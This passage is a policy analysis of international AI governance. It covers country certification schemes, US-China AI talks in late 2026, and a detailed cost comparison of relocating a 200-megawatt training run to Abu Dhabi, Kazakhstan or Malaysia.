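*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would check whether a country's laws and regulators met agreed standards for AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

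This proposal addresses relocation fairly directly. A developer couldn't avoid the limits by registering a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, because certification depends on how well the government there supervises data centers. A host country that let one developer ignore the limits would risk the certification of its whole economy, so its other exporters would have good reason to complain.

The import ban has the weakness that the Montreal Protocol's members discovered. AI could soon be used to make almost everything, so the ban would be either nearly impossible to apply or so broad that members would hesitate to use it. The chip export ban seems more practical and would give the organization some influence over hosts that aren't yet self-sufficient.

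The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries that need closer monitoring, is a precedent for the certification itself. It put the UAE on the list in 2022 and removed it in 2024 after reforms. The UAE had a strong incentive to cooperate because the listing threatened its business as a financial center. A country that wants to host AI companies from around the world might respond the same way, but one with a single, state-backed customer probably wouldn't.

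Certification also creates a new risk that training runs will move from strict members to lax ones. A government could pass a good disclosure rule, get its certificate, and then never check what operators report. The organization would need to review the laws and also test enforcement with visits and independent power readings.

### Where talks stand in late 2026

None of these proposals is close to becoming a treaty. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but had announced no limits on training and no exchange of data about chips or electricity.

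Both promises date from Trump and Xi's meeting in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "SI" where Beijing writes "AI". On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

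Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Chinese state media as reporting that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control. Such a promise covers how armies use finished models, so neither government has to find out who is training which models.

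BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and, as its title suggests, reports that the two countries' leaders agreed on basic limits for AI. Such an agreement is hard to reconcile with what Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders the same day, which was "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

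The incident channel may prove the most useful result for verification, although it would cover accidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Regulators who receive these reports could later ask about large training runs too. MIRI's researchers also want to reach their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures.

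Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He thinks the modest results in September may already be close to the most the US-Chinese relationship allows, because the United States is ahead in AI and China believes it can catch up.

The two governments are also competing for the countries that might host relocated runs. The United States can offer or withhold chips, and its new rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. At a recent summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi proposed a shared cloud platform to give developing countries an alternative to Western AI systems. A host that can turn to either side has less to fear from trade measures by one of them, so both would have to agree to put a holdout under the kind of pressure that MIRI's draft relies on. Their presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami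 in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

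## What moving a 200-megawatt training run costs in each country

The earlier example of a company deciding whether to break a training limit used an invented moving cost of $0.5 billion. Published prices allow a better estimate. The estimate here is for a site with 200 MW of computers, or about 103,000 GB300s at 1.94 kW each. With a PUE of 1.2, the site would draw 240 MW from the grid and use 2.1 TWh a year.

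Electricity for this site would cost several times more in Malaysia than in Kazakhstan. But the chips are so expensive that a delay of a month or two can cost more than cheaper electricity would save in a year.

| | UAE (Abu Dhabi) | Kazakhstan (Ekibastuz) | Malaysia (Johor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price per kWh | About 7.8 cents | From 2.5 cents on offer; 7.2 cents for ordinary businesses | 11 to 14 cents |
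| Time to power | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE due in 2026 | First phase due in 2027, second by 2029 | Many sites already connected; new ones need approval |
| License status for US chips | Listed companies need none; G42's exemption ends in April 2027 | License needed; Firebird's covers 45,000 chips | License needed, except for US-headquartered recipients |
| Network distance | About 5,000 km from Frankfurt | 70 to 90 milliseconds from outside hubs | Next to Singapore's undersea cables |
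| Physical risk | High: drones hit two data centers in 2026 | At peace, but short of power | Low |
| Exposure to theft or seizure | The main local company has close ties to the ruling family | A state-owned company supplies power and network | Courts with a fairly good reputation, but many middlemen |
| Who can see the power use | The utility, G42, possibly US officials | Kazakhtelecom, and the grid operator or power plant | The utility and the energy regulator |

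Network distance matters least, because a training run inside one site makes little use of its outside connection. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by a regional economic research office, lists Singapore's network cables among Malaysia's attractions, but these cables help more with serving finished models than with training. The study also notes that Malaysia has little seismic activity and that investors trust its legal enforcement more than its neighbors'.

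Kazakhstan's government may have more control over a site. In *Kazakhstan Implements the «70/30» Model for Energy Infrastructure Modernization*, the country's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development says a new law designates data centers as strategic facilities. Strategic status often gives a government a say in who may own or buy a site.

### What the electricity costs

Kazakhstan's offer of 2.5 cents per kWh is plausible but leaves little margin. Qazaq Green's *Kazakhstan sets maximum electricity tariffs for 2026–2032* (2025) gives a cap of 9.50 tenge per kWh for GRES-1, the plant next to the site. That is just under 2 cents at 483 tenge to the dollar, the exchange rate in a document from the development bank EBRD. The remaining half cent has to cover power lines, backup and everything else. Power from GRES-2, which is capped at 15.67 tenge, would cost 3.2 cents before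 delivery.

The price could also rise. Zhakyp Khairushev of Kazakhstan's chamber of entrepreneurs wants data centers to pay for their own network upgrades, backup and balancing, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan’s Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions*. If the special offer ended, the site might pay the ordinary Kazakh business rate, which was 7.2 cents in June 2025, according to GlobalPetrolPrices's *Kazakhstan electricity prices*.

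In Abu Dhabi, industrial customers above 1 MW pay 36.6 fils per kWh at peak times and 27.0 otherwise, according to the 2025 tariff of ADDC, a local power distributor. An older ADDC guide defines peak times as 10 am to 10 pm from June to September. For a constant load, the average is:

- 12 hours × 122 days = 1,464 hours, or 16.7% of the year
- 27.0 + (0.167 × 9.6) ≈ 28.6 fils, or 7.8 cents

A large data center might not pay this rate. The older guide lists only 20 fils for commercial customers, and MENA TECH reports on a planned tariff that would charge large users what it costs to supply them. Rates also vary within the UAE. Dubai charges 38 fils plus a fuel surcharge of 6 fils, or about 12 cents, according to DEWA's *Slab Tariff*.

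Malaysia is the most expensive of the three. PlusXnergy's *July 2025 TNB Tariff Update* (2025), published by a solar company, lists a high-voltage rate of 43.03 sen per kWh plus a monthly charge of RM31.21 for each kilowatt of peak demand. A site that runs all the time spreads that charge over about 730 hours a month:

- RM31.21 ÷ 730 hours ≈ 4.3 sen per kWh
- 43.0 + 4.3 = 47.3 sen, or 11.2 cents at RM4.21 to the dollar

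This is close to the average basic tariff of 45.40 sen given by TNB, the national utility. But the biggest data centers may pay more. Tang (2025), in *Data centres in Malaysia to pay 10%–15% more for electricity, analysts say*, reports an "ultra-high voltage" category averaging about 60 sen, or 14.2 cents. The exchange rate comes from a figure in Varadhan and Tang's *Malaysia data centres battle higher power costs, unclear pricing*. A stronger ringgit would raise both prices in dollars.

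Malaysia's price also changes every month with the cost of fuel. The regulator lists a rebate of 8.91 sen for November 2025 and 6.42 sen for December (Energy Commission, 2026). The November rebate would cut the price to 9.1 cents. In April 2026, however, analysts expected utility costs to rise because the war in Iran had made gas and coal more expensive (Cheng, 2026, *Data centre projects still viable in Malaysia despite surging energy prices*). The war could therefore raise electricity costs even for a developer who chose Malaysia to avoid it.

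For comparison, American industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, 7.3% more than a year earlier, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026).

| Price | Cents per kWh | One year | Ninety days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, advertised | 2.5 | $53 million | $13 million |
| Kazakhstan, ordinary businesses | 7.2 | $151 million | $37 million |
| Abu Dhabi, industrial | 7.8 | $164 million | $40 million |
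| United States, industrial average | 9.64 | $203 million | $50 million |
| Malaysia, high voltage | 11.2 | $236 million | $58 million |
| Malaysia, analysts' estimate | 14.2 | $299 million | $74 million |

Moving a 200-megawatt training run from the United States to Ekibastuz would save about $150 million a year at the advertised price. Moving it to Malaysia would probably save nothing on electricity.

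### A yearly budget

Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion for 1 GW, which implies $6 billion for 200 MW. This is probably too low, because the chips alone would cost $7.1 billion at the roughly $69,000 per chip in ByteDance's Malaysian deal, and Firebird's price of $40 million per megawatt would give $8 billion. If the developer writes off $6 billion over five years, that is $1.2 billion a year, or $100 million a month.

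The security consultants put protection at up to 5% of construction costs. That would be $300 million, or $60 million a year, if those costs include the chips, and $15 million a year if they cover only the building, which might account for a quarter of the total. Basic fencing, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, according to EnterpriseAM.

The budget below applies the full 5% to Abu Dhabi and 1% to the others. It also includes an expected loss, which is the yearly chance of losing everything at the site multiplied by $6 billion. Nobody has good data on these chances, so the budget uses illustrative values of 2% for Abu Dhabi, 0.5% for Kazakhstan, and 0.1% each for Malaysia and the United States.

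| Millions of dollars a year | Kazakhstan | United States | Malaysia | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Electricity | 53 | 203 | 236 | 164 |
| Protection | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Expected loss | 30 | 6 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 1,295 | 1,421 | 1,454 | 1,544 |

Even in Malaysia, electricity is only about a sixth of the total cost. The budget leaves out interest, staff, maintenance and taxes. It also leaves out the risk of someone stealing the model weights, because nobody knows what an unreleased model is worth. If the developer valued its weights at $10 billion, each percentage point in the yearly chance of theft would add $100 million a year in expected losses.

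### What a month of delay costs

If the chips are installed before the power is ready, the developer loses about $100 million a month. That is slightly more than it would save in a year by paying 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity ($53 million) instead of 7 cents ($147 million). The $0.5 billion moving cost assumed earlier equals the loss from a five-month delay.

If the US government takes three months to approve the chips before the developer buys them, the developer loses time but doesn't bear the chips' depreciation. In those three months, better training methods would let a rival get the same result with about a quarter less computing. The developer may also have to pay for an empty building, which would come to about $8 million a month if the building cost $1.5 billion and lasts fifteen years.

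A developer can limit its losses by ordering chips only after it has both the license and the grid connection. But chip suppliers have waiting lists, and a developer that orders late may lose its place.

Kazakhstan has the greatest risk of expensive delays, because its first data centers should open before the country has a stable power surplus. The Prime Minister lists about 1 GW of new generating capacity for 2027, 3.9 GW for 2028 and 5.7 GW for 2029. The largest new plant in Ekibastuz, GRES-3, will open in stages between 2029 and 2032. If shortages kept the computers idle for a tenth of the year, the developer would lose $120 million, which is most of what it saves by buying electricity in Kazakhstan instead of the United States.

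Abu Dhabi is adding capacity specifically for data centers. Khaleej Times' *Taqa, EWEC announce financial closing for 1GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* (2025) puts the cost of one such plant at 3.6 billion dirhams, or just under $1 billion. The site's 240 MW share would cost about $235 million. That is less than the cost of leaving its chips idle for two and a half months, so a developer in a hurry could justify paying for the capacity.

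Malaysia has more existing capacity, but approval for a new site isn't guaranteed. AMRO reports that Johor rejected about 30% of data center applications between June and October 2024, mainly because operators hadn't shown that they would use resources sustainably. TNB is now spending RM43 billion on its grid, partly to connect data centers faster, according to The Sun Daily's *TNB’s RM43 billion grid plan targets data centre growth* (2026).

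Moving abroad doesn't necessarily save time. Brookings says the United States is one of the fastest countries at getting power to new data centers, although a grid connection can take years in some regions. American developers are also building their own power plants beside data centers faster than developers in most other large economies.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

Kazakhstan's cost advantage depends on the site opening on time. Running there costs $126 million a year less than in the United States, or $630 million less over five years, but six months with the chips idle would cancel that saving. If the site had to pay the ordinary business price for electricity, 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the saving would shrink to $28 million a year, and six idle weeks would cancel all five years of it.

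Abu Dhabi's last place depends mostly on the invented 2% chance of losing the site. With a chance of 0.5%, the same as Kazakhstan's, its total falls to $1,454 million and ties with Malaysia's. If, in addition, the 5% for protection applied only to the building, its total would fall to $1,409 million, slightly less than the United States'.

Investors seem to take the physical risk seriously. According to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*, the conflict led many Western operators to turn from the Middle East to Southeast Asia in 2026, even though Abu Dhabi's industrial electricity is about 30% cheaper than Malaysia's. The Malaysian company YTL Power doubled the planned capacity of its Kulai site to 1.2 GW.

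Taxes could matter more than any of this. AMRO describes a Malaysian scheme that lets new digital infrastructure companies deduct an extra 60% or 100% of their capital spending. At Malaysia's standard corporate tax rate of 24%, a 60% allowance on $6 billion of spending would be worth up to $864 million, nearly as much as the five-year difference between Malaysian and Kazakh electricity bills. The developer would need enough taxable profit in Malaysia to use it, and the chips would have to qualify. Orda.kz says investors in Ekibastuz may get tax incentives too, so the cost ranking could depend on private negotiations.

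### Renting a site instead of building one

All these figures assume a developer builds a site and uses it for five years. Building one for a single ninety-day run is hard to justify, and the electricity contracts make it harder. Kazakhstan may offer investors "take-or-pay" contracts of 10 to 20 years, which oblige them to pay for reserved power whether they use it or not. If such a contract charged the full 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a developer would commit to paying at least $526 million for a run that needs $13 million of electricity.

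Malaysia has a milder version, which requires data centers to declare their demand for each year and reach 85% of their declared maximum, according to W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026). This site would have to reach at least 204 MW. A site that ran for three months and then stood empty would fall short, and the utility and the regulator would notice.

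A tenant avoids these obligations but pays more per day. Tencent's reported contract in Sydney costs $800 million for 10,000 chips over three years, or about $73 per chip per day. At that price, renting 103,000 chips for ninety days would cost about $680 million, compared with $300 million in depreciation on a developer's own equipment over the same period. The rent probably also covers electricity. If the landlord insisted on a three-year lease, the bill would be $8.2 billion, more than the cost of building.

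Electricity prices hardly matter to a tenant. The Kazakh and Malaysian bills for ninety days differ by $45 million, less than 7% of that rent.

For a tenant, the ranking therefore depends mainly on which country has spare data center capacity, and Malaysia comes first. In early 2026, the utility TNB supplied 36 data center projects with a combined maximum demand of 4.5 GW, but they were using only 1.05 GW, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). Much of the other 3.45 GW probably belongs to customers who haven't installed their chips yet, so it isn't all for rent. A tenant could still reasonably hope to find space there, but finding 103,000 chips already installed would be much harder.

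Kazakhstan comes last because customers have already reserved the 215 MW that Qazinform reports for the first phase. A new tenant would have to take over an existing reservation or wait for the second phase. Abu Dhabi might have space in its first 200 MW if OpenAI still hasn't signed a lease, but the training run would need nearly all of it.

### How much each host depends on American chips

In all three countries, someone local can see a 240 MW load, and a developer needs American chips to compete at the frontier. The countries differ much more in what they would lose if the US government stopped approving chip exports to them.

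Malaysia would lose the most business right away, because it has the most data centers already running on American hardware. The UAE has tied itself most closely to the United States, and its 5 GW campus depends on years of further chip deliveries. Kazakhstan has little running yet, so it has less to lose, and it belongs to a Chinese AI initiative.

Cheap coal power would also make Chinese chips less expensive to run in Kazakhstan. Huawei's chips are estimated to need 75% more electricity than Google's. If the gap with Nvidia's chips were the same, switching from Nvidia to Huawei would add about $39 million a year to the electricity bill in Ekibastuz, $123 million in Abu Dhabi and $177 million in Malaysia.

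But Kazakhstan couldn't make that switch soon, because the site would need 420 MW instead of 240, and the three data centers planned for 2027 total only 304 MW. Until the second phase opens, a developer who wants to train a frontier model in Ekibastuz will need the more efficient American chips, and more than twice as many as Firebird's license allows.
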